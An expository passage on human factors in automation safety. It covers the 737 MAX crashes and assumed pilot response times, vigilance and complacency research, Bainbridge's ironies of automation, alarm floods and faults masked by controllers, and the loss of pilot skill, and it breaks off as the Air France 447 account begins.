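On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and the reading from its left sensor quickly rose to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The crew faced the same stick shaker and disagreeing instruments, plus a general caution alert. The captain only partly countered the first nose-down movement. After a second one, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and used them to turn off the electric trim. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. They could now re-trim only with the hand-turned wheel, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review points out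 gets harder to turn at higher speeds and when the aircraft is further out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, someone made two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. All three crews acted, and the Ethiopian pilots even chose the right switches, so an analyst who asked only whether they had recognised the failure might have counted their response as a success. Three flights are far too few to measure a failure rate, but they are evidence against a low one. If crews failed one time in ten, two or more failures in three independent encounters would happen less than 3% of the time.

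### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots' responses. This finding is separate from the question of whether the crews deserved any blame. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a correct response but included no instructions for treating multiple alerts, so the board worried that other aircraft might have the same weakness.

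The problem with alerts extends beyond one aircraft. Mumaw, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, reviewed 46 airline accidents from 1998 to 2014. In the vast majority, the crew either got no alert about the hazard or got one that did not help them enough.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, without formally validating them for the MAX. Those assumptions may have been reasonable for the earlier aircraft, but on the MAX the same fault could also make the MCAS software push the nose down, which changed what the crew had to deal with. The team also found that Boeing had relied on pilots as the main protection before trying to remove the hazard or design around it, contrary to the company's own instructions for safe design.

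### Assumed and measured response times

Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within about four seconds, which the House Committee says matched FAA guidance. The committee also quotes the joint review's finding that no studies supported the guidance on recognition and reaction times.

There isn't much to replace it with. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) of the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, describe a literature search they did for the FAA. They found few usable figures, partly because manufacturers treat their own data as proprietary. The table combines some of the figures they give with those from Boeing and from Chandra and colleagues.

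| Event | Seconds | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway stabiliser on the 737 MAX | 4 | Boeing's assumption |
| Runaway pitch trim in a light aircraft | 10.5 on average, to first action | Simulator study, 25 pilots |
| Alert that needs immediate action | 8–11, to begin responding | Simulator studies of one aircraft, early 1980s |
| Collision-avoidance advisory | 5, to begin the manoeuvre | FAA's assumption |
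| Collision-avoidance advisory | 1–7, to first control input | Simulator study, 1989 |
| Loss of both engines to a bird strike | 35, to recognise it and decide what to do | NTSB's assumption in an accident analysis |

The 8 to 11 seconds consist of two or three seconds to notice the message, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to start doing it. Even at the fastest of these times for noticing and starting to act, a four-second limit leaves the pilot one second to decide.

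Operators decide faster when the alert specifies what to do. A collision-avoidance advisory tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the five-second response the FAA assumes is close to what researchers measured. In a later study, pilots were warned about the other aircraft 40 seconds before the advisory and responded to it in under two seconds on average. They took longer than normal when the advisory reversed an earlier one, for example from "descend" to "climb".

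The 35-second figure comes from the investigation of the Airbus that ditched in the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds disabled both engines. To determine whether the plane could have glided back to an airport, investigators had to decide how long a crew would reasonably need before turning. Cardosi and colleagues note that the figure was not based on referenced data. It mattered because, according to the board's accident report, some simulator pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway, but an attempt that included the 35-second delay failed.

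The runaway trim study is the closest in the table to what happened on the MAX, though its subjects were general aviation pilots in a simulated six-seat Piper, not airline crews. All but one of the 25 pilots took longer than three seconds to respond. They then took another 35 seconds on average to pull the circuit breaker that removed the fault, and the slowest took 110. The time to first action can therefore be a poor measure of how long the danger lasts. Chandra and colleagues also cite a 1986 study of ground-proximity warnings in which pilots responded within about five seconds but raised the nose too slowly and too little to survive many of the encounters.

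An average response time can leave out the operators who never find the right response, and a safety analyst should worry about them most. Cardosi and colleagues describe a simulation in which an autopilot stopped a descent to keep the aircraft from going too fast, contrary to the pilots' instructions. Only 7 of the 16 pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed, and those seven took 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added cues that pointed out the conflict, all the pilots responded appropriately, and faster.

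The measured times in the table all come from simulators. Cardosi and colleagues advise treating simulator results as a best case, since fatigue, workload and many other factors can make performance worse in actual operation.

### Why test pilots predict line pilots poorly

Manufacturers often check assumptions about crews with their own test pilots. The joint review noted that Boeing frequently used flight-test pilots, including the chief pilot, to validate key design decisions. Line pilots, who fly for airlines every day, differ from test pilots in ways relevant to those assumptions.

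Cardosi and colleagues explain that experts in any field process information and diagnose problems differently from novices. Test pilots have typically graduated from special schools, where they fly many types of aircraft and learn to evaluate how an aircraft handles. A test pilot who has helped to develop a system and plan its test also knows what the system does and roughly what is about to fail. The Lion Air pilots had neither advantage, and they could not have recognised MCAS by name because Boeing had left it out of the information it gave to pilots.

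Even ordinary memory procedures are less dependable than Boeing's fourth assumption implied. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which airline pilots sat in front of a poster of a cockpit while the experimenter described the signs of five failures, including runaway stabiliser trim, without naming them. The pilots struggled to identify the causes and choose the right procedures, and they left out steps, added some or did them in the wrong order. The error rate would not carry over to a real aircraft, which gives far more cues than a poster, but the pilots were allowed to consult the handbook.

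Test pilots are still useful in this work because they can fly an immature aircraft safely and are trained to look for doubtful assumptions about other pilots. The slow reaction that Boeing rated catastrophic came from a test pilot, who took more than ten seconds, so Boeing had good reason to expect that some line pilots would take that long too.

### Changes since the crashes

Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The new version compares the readings from the two sensors and stays off if they disagree, activates only once each time the angle of attack rises, and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. Pilots also need simulator training on it. These changes make the automation fail less often and make its failures easier to recover from.

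In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to Cardosi and colleagues, section 119 requires the FAA to ensure that a manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. Section 128 requires operational assessments to include airline pilots with different levels of experience and pilots from foreign airlines. A later FAA notice, N 8900.649, covers the use of airline pilots in the evaluations that set training requirements for new aircraft.

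FAA staff interviewed by Cardosi and colleagues welcomed including airline pilots in tests but had doubts about including foreign pilots. The FAA does not control foreign pilots' training, so evaluators would not know how to interpret a failure, and greater variation among pilots means a test needs more of them to show a reliable trend. These difficulties are real, but Boeing sells aircraft all over the world, and both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines. If crews vary too much for a small test to give a clear result, assuming a single response time for all of them is probably unsafe.

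In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16:

- A-19-10 and A-19-11 would make Boeing, and then the makers of all other US-certified transport aircraft, consider every alert that could accompany a failure wherever they had assumed an immediate and correct response.
- A-19-12 asks the FAA to notify foreign regulators.
- A-19-13 and A-19-14 ask it to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and then to write them into its rules and guidance.
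- A-19-15 and A-19-16 ask it to set standards for systems that show pilots which action comes first, and then to require such systems.

Progress on A-19-13 has been slow. More than four years after it was issued, Cardosi and colleagues judged the available data on response times and errors insufficient to assess manufacturers' assumptions. They recommended more research and a repository of pilot performance data.

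In December 2025 the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, published *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests*, guidance from a working group that a Boeing specialist chairs. The group observes that regulators already call for representative pilots but give no detailed criteria for choosing them. For certification tests, it ranks airline and other operational pilots as the first choice and development test pilots as the last. It advises against using any test pilot who helped develop the design or plan the scenarios. It suggests three to five crews, with some pilots near the minimum experience for the aircraft and others with more than 3,000 flight hours.

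The guidance is voluntary, and it allows for cost, confidentiality and the difficulty of finding pilots. With the regulator's approval, a manufacturer can still use its own test pilots if they have flown for an airline. GAMA's references also include the FAA circular that the House Committee cited for the four-second presumption.

### What it would take to validate an assumption

Every safety analysis, including any that Boeing's critics might propose, assumes something about the operator. Leaving the operator out amounts to assuming that they always fail. Nuclear designers can make that assumption for half an hour because a reactor's automatic systems can shut it down and start cooling it. An airliner that could survive any failure for half an hour without its pilots would be close to a pilotless aircraft. An analysis that ignored the crew would also miss the malfunctions that pilots deal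 with successfully, which accident statistics already leave out.

Boeing's assumptions followed FAA guidance, and the joint review accepted that the existing standards on response times had served the industry well for decades. In the five years before the review, the world's airlines averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. That record supports the assumptions for the aircraft that produced it, but it is weaker evidence about a new function that can cause a new kind of emergency when a familiar sensor fault occurs.

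Many aviation specialists don't want to assign operators a probability of error. Cardosi and colleagues call it misguided to give pilots an estimated error rate as if they were components, because a person, unlike a component, can't be expected to behave the same way under the same conditions. They cite interviews in which no manufacturer found such probabilities necessary or useful for certification. The objection to false precision is fair, but an analyst who assumes that the crew will respond correctly has in effect set their probability of failure to zero in the formula. The process engineers' figure of 0.1 is crude, but it allows for failure.

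Measuring the probability properly would take many crews. If five crews face a simulated failure and all of them recover, the true probability that a crew fails to recover could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five crews in a row would succeed about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that crews fail less than one time in ten, a manufacturer would need 29 successes without a failure, and to show less than one in a hundred, it would need 299. The crews would also have to be typical line pilots who did not know what was coming, and they would have to face every alert that the real fault produces. No manufacturer is likely to do this for every failure on its list.

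An easier check is to work out what happens if the assumption is wrong. The joint review recommended that the FAA examine every "major" hazard for which crew action is a key protection, to see whether it could be catastrophic. It also recommended that the FAA routinely question manufacturers' assumptions and demand evidence for them. Engineers can simulate a ten-second delay without knowing how many pilots would take that long. If the aircraft survives the delay, a rough estimate of pilots' response times is enough. If it does not, engineers have to find strong evidence that crews will be faster or change the design so that speed matters less, for instance by using both sensors.

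Such a check works only if people can find the assumption later. Boeing recorded its assumptions about MCAS in internal coordination sheets, separately from the system that tracked design requirements. The joint review found no obvious way for engineers to ensure that the assumptions stayed valid as the design changed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator and the hazard rating stayed the same, but the joint review found no updated safety analysis of the software. After such a change, engineers need to repeat the test with the complete fault and, once the aircraft is in service, compare what crews do with the assumed response. The earlier Lion Air flight was a chance to make that comparison. The day before the first crash, its crew met the fault, took several activations to recognise it and landed safely.

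## The expectation that the operator will monitor reliable automation

An operator has to notice a failure before responding to it. On the 737 MAX, several simultaneous alerts made the trouble hard to miss, but automation can also fail quietly, and then somebody has to be watching. Bainbridge gave two reasons to doubt that an operator will manage this. People can't keep watching for long when almost nothing happens. And if a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operators, they are in a poor position to check those decisions, however attentive they are.

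### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips as a watch went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

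Mackworth built a "Clock Test", in which a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step a second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while other accounts say 12 in half an hour, so the pointer skipped once every 100 to 150 steps on average. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

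Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth told one group that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals. The warning made no difference. Another group got a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder. They improved sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall.

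Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, reproduces results from three laboratories. People detected roughly 67–85% of the signals at the start and still detected between half and three-quarters after 80 to 120 minutes, so "impossible" is too strong. The National Research Council chapter reports that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. If a plant relies on one person to notice one fault, a miss rate of 15–33% at the start of the shift is probably a bigger problem than the decline that follows. Changing operators every half hour would only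 bring performance back to that starting level.

The remedy also depends on why people miss signals. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from background events, from the observer's criterion, the amount of evidence they want before reporting one. An ideal observer reports a signal when the evidence favours it by at least this ratio:

criterion = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

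p is the probability that an event is a signal. If both errors are equally bad and one event in 100 is a signal, the evidence has to favour a signal by 99 to 1. At one in 10,000, it has to be 9,999 to 1. Someone who discovers during a watch that signals are rarer than expected should therefore report fewer of them, even if they are just as alert.

Researchers have argued for sixty years about how much of the decrement a stricter criterion explains. Broadbent and Gregory found in the 1960s that the criterion rose during a watch while sensitivity stayed the same, but Mackworth and Taylor found in 1963 that sensitivity fell. A common compromise was that slow tasks mostly change the criterion and fast ones also reduce sensitivity. The Dalhousie review casts doubt on many of the reported losses of sensitivity, partly because an observer who stops looking for a while produces data that resemble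 a loss of sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also supports the criterion explanation. If this explanation is right, a bored operator can often still see the fault but hesitates to report it, and a manager who criticises operators for false alarms will make them more hesitant.

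### From the laboratory to the control room

Critics have long objected that real monitoring differs from the Clock Test. *Vigilance impossible* cites Mackie, who pointed out in 1987 that people outside the laboratory seldom get the chance to sit and stare at one thing. Elliott, an earlier critic, noted that close simulations of sonar and radar search had never shown the vigilance decrement found in the laboratory, and that most two-hour watches showed no fatigue effect.

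Studies of more complicated tasks have given contradictory results. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, though they still missed signals. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, performance declined from the first signal.

The evidence on driving is no clearer. A review by Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks that researchers use to study drivers' vigilance. Still, drivers who monitored a simulated, partly automated car for 40 minutes got worse at detecting hazards. Their job was much like that of the test driver in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018.

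Some differences between the laboratory and the plant favour the operator. A wrong temperature may stay on the screen for an hour, whereas a skipped step on the Mackworth clock lasts only a moment. Operators can also invent ways to make the job less passive. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports that the psychologist Brian Shackel's scores in a 1952 version of the test did not drop even after days without sleep. Shackel paced the room, counted the clicks and pressed the button when his count disagreed with the pointer, usually within the 15 seconds allowed.

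People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are less frequent, and real failures are far rarer than the signals in laboratory experiments. Mackworth's participants got a signal about every two minutes, whereas the dye reactor's controller, in the safety calculation above, fails dangerously once in ten years. No experiment can reproduce a ten-year wait, so designers can't use the laboratory results to estimate what share of faults an operator will miss. But the results give them no reason to assume that the share is small.

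### Complacency

Bainbridge also wrote that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She gave no evidence for this, and nobody properly tested its effect on performance for ten years. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed, and it did miss some.

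For some participants the routine's reliability stayed the same throughout, either high (it caught about 88% of malfunctions) or low (about 56%). For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths for those whose routine varied.

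In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the system. They did it very well, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Participants in the main experiment could presumably have watched the gauges too, but they were busy steering and managing fuel. The problem in the main experiment therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when people have nothing else to do. It may also be more relevant, because most control-room workers and pilots have other duties.

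The automation in this study failed several times a session, so most people would not call it reliable. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. Among participants who also had other tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came near the end than near the start. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

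Researchers disagree about whether this behavior should be called complacency. To show complacency, a researcher needs to know how often people checked the automation and how often they should have. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a low detection rate establishes neither. If a fault stays visible for ten seconds and an operator glances at the gauge every thirty, the operator will catch a third of the faults. Yet thirty seconds may be a sensible interval for someone who is also steering an aircraft.

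The argument is stronger for more reliable machines. If the dye reactor's controller failed dangerously once in ten years, a team of operators who checked it every minute, day and night, would make more than five million checks to find that one failure. Nobody would call operators careless for checking less often.

The 1993 results don't fully fit this account. People with the variable routine did far better than those with a constantly good or constantly poor one. The variable routine's average reliability was between those of the other two, so if people had matched their checking to average reliability, this group's performance should have been in between as well. Perhaps the changes kept reminding them that the routine could fail, or perhaps it is reasonable to check an unpredictable machine more often. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

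The dispute matters less to designers than it seems, because it is largely about whether to blame the operator. Even if all operators divide their attention sensibly, they may check the automation too little to notice faults as reliably as the safety analysis requires.

Automation bias is a related problem that concerns advice more than monitoring. A complacent operator at the dye plant doesn't look at the thermometer, while an operator with automation bias resumes the feed because the screen says "resume feed", although the thermometer in plain view shows 25 °C. Researchers call this second mistake a commission error. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Complacency and automation bias overlap here, since the operator may have missed the problem by not checking. Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena,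 with attention central to both. They report that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not solve it.

### Checking a machine that decides better

An operator who never got bored or distracted would still face the other difficulty. Bainbridge's argument about it can be set out like this:

1. A company gives a decision to a computer because the computer makes it better than the operator. It is faster, takes more variables into account and applies more exact criteria.
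2. To check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, the operator would have to work out the right decision at the same speed.
3. The operator can't do that, or the company would not have needed the computer.
4. The operator can therefore judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.
5. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to recognise an acceptable one.

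Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

The first premise is often false, since a company that automated to save money may have operators who make better decisions than the machine. The second is the weakest, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, a controller makes hundreds of small valve adjustments to hold the dye reactor at a steady temperature. No operator could verify each one, but the operator only needs a thermometer to see whether they are working. Monitoring is therefore quite possible if the thermometer is separate from the controller's own sensor and the operator sees any deviation while there is still time to correct it.

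Monitoring is harder when good and bad results look alike. A hospital program might weigh thirty facts about a patient and recommend 40 mg of a drug. The pharmacist can see that 40 mg is within the permitted range and would stop a dose of 400 mg. But if the right dose for this patient was 25 mg, nothing on the screen shows the error, and the harm may take days to appear. Checking whether a recommendation is acceptable catches absurd errors but few plausible ones. People who review AI output often have the same problem.

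So Bainbridge's conclusion holds when nobody can tell from the outcome, in time to act, whether the decision was right. For those cases, she proposed making the computer decide with methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. The company then loses some of the advantage it bought the computer for. Checking the computer also takes the operator's time. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

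### Who watches the alarm

Because people are poor at monitoring, Bainbridge wanted an audible automatic alarm to do it for them. But she also asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. An alarm may be silent because all is well or because it has failed, like the one on the firefighting water supply that stayed silent after someone had shut the water off. Strauch makes the same point about cockpits and control rooms generally, where an operator who relies on alerts has to keep monitoring in case the alerts fail.

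Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary. Each extra alarm can fail as well, but plants do have a way out of the regress, which is to test alarms on a schedule so that nobody has to notice that they have failed. If an alarm fails at a constant rate and only a test reveals the failure, the chance that it is dead when needed is roughly:

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If an alarm fails once in twenty years on average and technicians test it every year, the chance that it won't work when needed is about one in forty. Testing it only every five years raises that chance to about one in eight, which is worse than the one-in-ten chance of failure that process engineers commonly assume for the operator who responds to it. Designers can also choose equipment that fails obviously, such as an alarm that sounds when it loses its own power or signal. Bainbridge recommended that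 automatic systems in general fail obviously.

Working alarms also cause trouble when there are too many of them. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and hydrocarbon liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave. About five hours later some 20 tonnes of it escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. HSE's investigators found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

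That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds. Pilots in the simulator studies described earlier took about ten seconds to begin responding to an alert. At the pilots' speed, two operators sharing the work perfectly could have begun responding to about 130 of the 275 alarms, with no time to think about what the alarms had in common.

HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes. The control-room graphics gave no overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. But the operators had hours to work out that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it, and a stream of separate alarms is a poor way to show that.

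Even careful designers can produce alarm floods like this. An engineer who considers one pump or tank will usually want a warning if it goes wrong, but one fault in a connected plant disturbs many pumps and tanks, so the warnings arrive together. Bainbridge had written in 1983 that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators, and that they would preferably have some form of alarm analysis, in which the computer works out which alarms matter. An operator who relies on this analysis has to trust another piece of automation.

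### Faults that the controller hides

An alarm that works perfectly can also sound too late, because a controller may compensate for a fault and so "camouflage" it, as Bainbridge put it. The measured variable stays normal until the controller can no longer compensate.

The dye reactor shows how. Say the reaction needs 40 units of cooling, and the cooling jacket can supply 100 with its valve fully open. The controller holds the valve 40% open and the temperature stays on target. Now scale builds up in the jacket and takes away 10 units of capacity every week. To get the same 40 units, the controller opens the valve further:

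| Week | Cooling available | Valve opening | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% | On target |
| 2 | 80 | 50% | On target |
| 4 | 60 | 67% | On target |
| 5 | 50 | 80% | On target |
| 6 | 40 | 100% | On target |
| 7 | 30 | 100% | Rising |

An operator who faithfully checked the temperature would see nothing wrong for six weeks. In the seventh week the reactor overheats, apparently without warning, and the operator can no longer respond as usual by opening the cooling valve. A worker who adjusted the valve by hand would probably have noticed the change.

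The same thing happened in the air in February 1985, when a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. The wheel's position showed how much the autopilot was compensating, but the pilots were concentrating on the engine and the falling airspeed and were not looking at it. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously hurt.

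Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems should also monitor the variables they control for unusual movements. At the dye plant, an alarm could sound when the valve is open much further than normal for that stage of the batch. This would have given several weeks' notice of the scale. However, the designer has to know what is normal at each stage and recognize that the valve's position can be a sign of trouble. A plant with several hundred controllers would also need several hundred of these alarms, and a serious upset would set off many of them at once.

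## The expectation that the operator will keep skills that are not used

A designer who relies on the operator to take over after a fault assumes that the operator can still control the process by hand and still knows how it behaves, perhaps years after it was automated. Bainbridge treated these as manual and cognitive skills, and expected both to fade without use. Later studies suggest that cognitive skills fade faster.

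### Manual skill

Bainbridge cited studies of process operators who had to move a variable, such as a temperature, to a new level. Experienced operators moved it quickly and smoothly with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. She wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the refinements of "gain and timing", meaning how large a correction to make and when. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the process like an inexperienced one.

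The dye reactor shows why gain and timing matter. Suppose the batch is at 39 °C and should be at 35 °C. Opening the cooling valve by one percentage point lowers the temperature by 1 °C, but the thermometer shows no change for 20 minutes and then shows the full drop at once. (A real reactor would respond more gradually.) A practised operator opens the valve by four points and waits. An unpractised operator checks the thermometer every ten minutes and each time moves the valve one and a half times as far as needed to correct the reading.

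| Minute | Practised operator | Unpractised operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 °C, opens valve 4 points | 39 °C, opens valve 6 points |
| 10 | 39 °C, waits | 39 °C, opens 6 more |
| 20 | 35 °C | 33 °C, closes 3 |
| 30 | 35 °C | 27 °C, closes 12 |
| 40 | 35 °C | 30 °C, closes 7.5 |
| 50 | 35 °C | 42 °C, opens 10.5 |

Ten minutes later the second batch reaches 49.5 °C, about as hot as the 1996 batch became before the staff overcooled it. The problem starts at minute 10, when the unpractised operator sees no change and repeats a correction whose effect has not yet appeared.

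In this example, the temperature swings grow only if the operator gets both the size and the timing of the corrections wrong. An operator who overcorrected by half but waited 20 minutes each time would see 39, 33, 36 and then 34.5 °C, and the batch would settle. If the operator made corrections of the right size but didn't wait, the temperature would swing between 31 and 39 °C indefinitely but stay within the permitted range.

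Bainbridge added that an unpractised operator has to wait for feedback and will find it hard to interpret. A thermometer reading of 27 °C at minute 30 could result from a stuck valve or from the operator's own corrections. The extra corrections also add to the workload.

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes a similar case on a runway approach, in which the pilots of an Airbus A321 chose to fly by hand into East Midlands airport in England. They had set up their guidance display wrongly and ended up slightly too high, but they had enough distance left to correct it. The aircraft then oscillated around the approach path, lost too much speed, landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. British investigators found no fault in the aircraft and considered the pilot's inadequate manual flying a significant contributory factor.

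### Knowledge of the process

Cognitive skill here means the ability to work out what a process is doing and what to do about it. According to Bainbridge, operators who teach themselves to run a plant form beliefs about how it can behave and use them to devise strategies to try. An operator who meets an unfamiliar fault needs the same knowledge.

Operators who only watch the process have trouble keeping this knowledge, because how easily they recall it depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge gave the example of a school subject that her readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. These operators also have trouble gaining the knowledge, because it develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. She expected trainees who learned the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it.

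Psychologists already had some evidence that manual and cognitive skills fade differently. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls if they had learned these skills well. They became significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues see the same difference in the rules for private flying. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in good weather, but may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

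Bainbridge's statement that physical skills deteriorate without use was too simple even in 1983, because a well-learned physical skill can survive a few months without any use.

### Tests of airline pilots

Airline pilots fly several hundred hours a year, mostly with the automation on, and are supposed to keep track of what it does. Casner and colleagues tested whether this is enough to maintain their skills. They had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, fly a simulator with different amounts of automation.

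Only two of the 16 pilots said that they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, turned off. Even so, they usually held their course, height and speed without either aid. During arrival they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 6% with everything off.

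The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one point to the next. None practised this in their regular flying. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment correctly. Their errors came later, when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three went below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one pilot finished without an error.

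The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly turned off the warnings that would have alerted the pilots. The pilots almost always said something was wrong, but they often did too little about it. When an altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although correct altimeters were in view. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times. Seven pilots said their airlines' regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest.

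These results support Bainbridge more on cognitive skill than on manual skill. They can't show that any pilot's skills had declined, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that regularly flew without the computers. The researchers also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors, and the researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the automation is on lose the ability to manage without it. But a pilot who was daydreaming that day might have made the same errors even with good skills.

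Ebbatson gave 66 pilots a harder test of hand-flying. They flew a Boeing 737 simulator with one engine out, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. They had to follow the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway, then abandon the landing. Examiners rated the handling of 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak, although all of them had just passed a licence check.

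A pilot's total flying hours had no significant relationship with performance. Career hours in less automated aircraft slightly affected how pilots moved the controls, but not how accurately the aircraft flew. The number of approaches flown by hand in the past month mattered more. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches held a steadier speed on the approach, with a correlation of 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in steadiness. Ebbatson compared practice with about 70 measures of performance, of which three or four would look significant by chance alone. Recent practice produced twelve significant results and career experience six, so the evidence for career experience is particularly weak.

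*Flying the Needles*, which compared long-haul with short-haul crews, found similar results. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings, and they followed the approach beams less accurately. The study also found that recent practice predicted performance much better than total experience or time since flight school did.

Neither study followed the same pilots over time. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may enjoy it and so practise more, which would produce the same correlation. Still, manual skill probably fades somewhat in pilots who seldom use it. Casner and colleagues studied fairly normal flights and counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, so they might have missed the loss of smoothness that Ebbatson measured with an engine out. But they also described the pilots' hand-flying as a little rusty.

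### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders almost two years later, and the French accident investigation authority, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight. This account follows its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with the captain resting and two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

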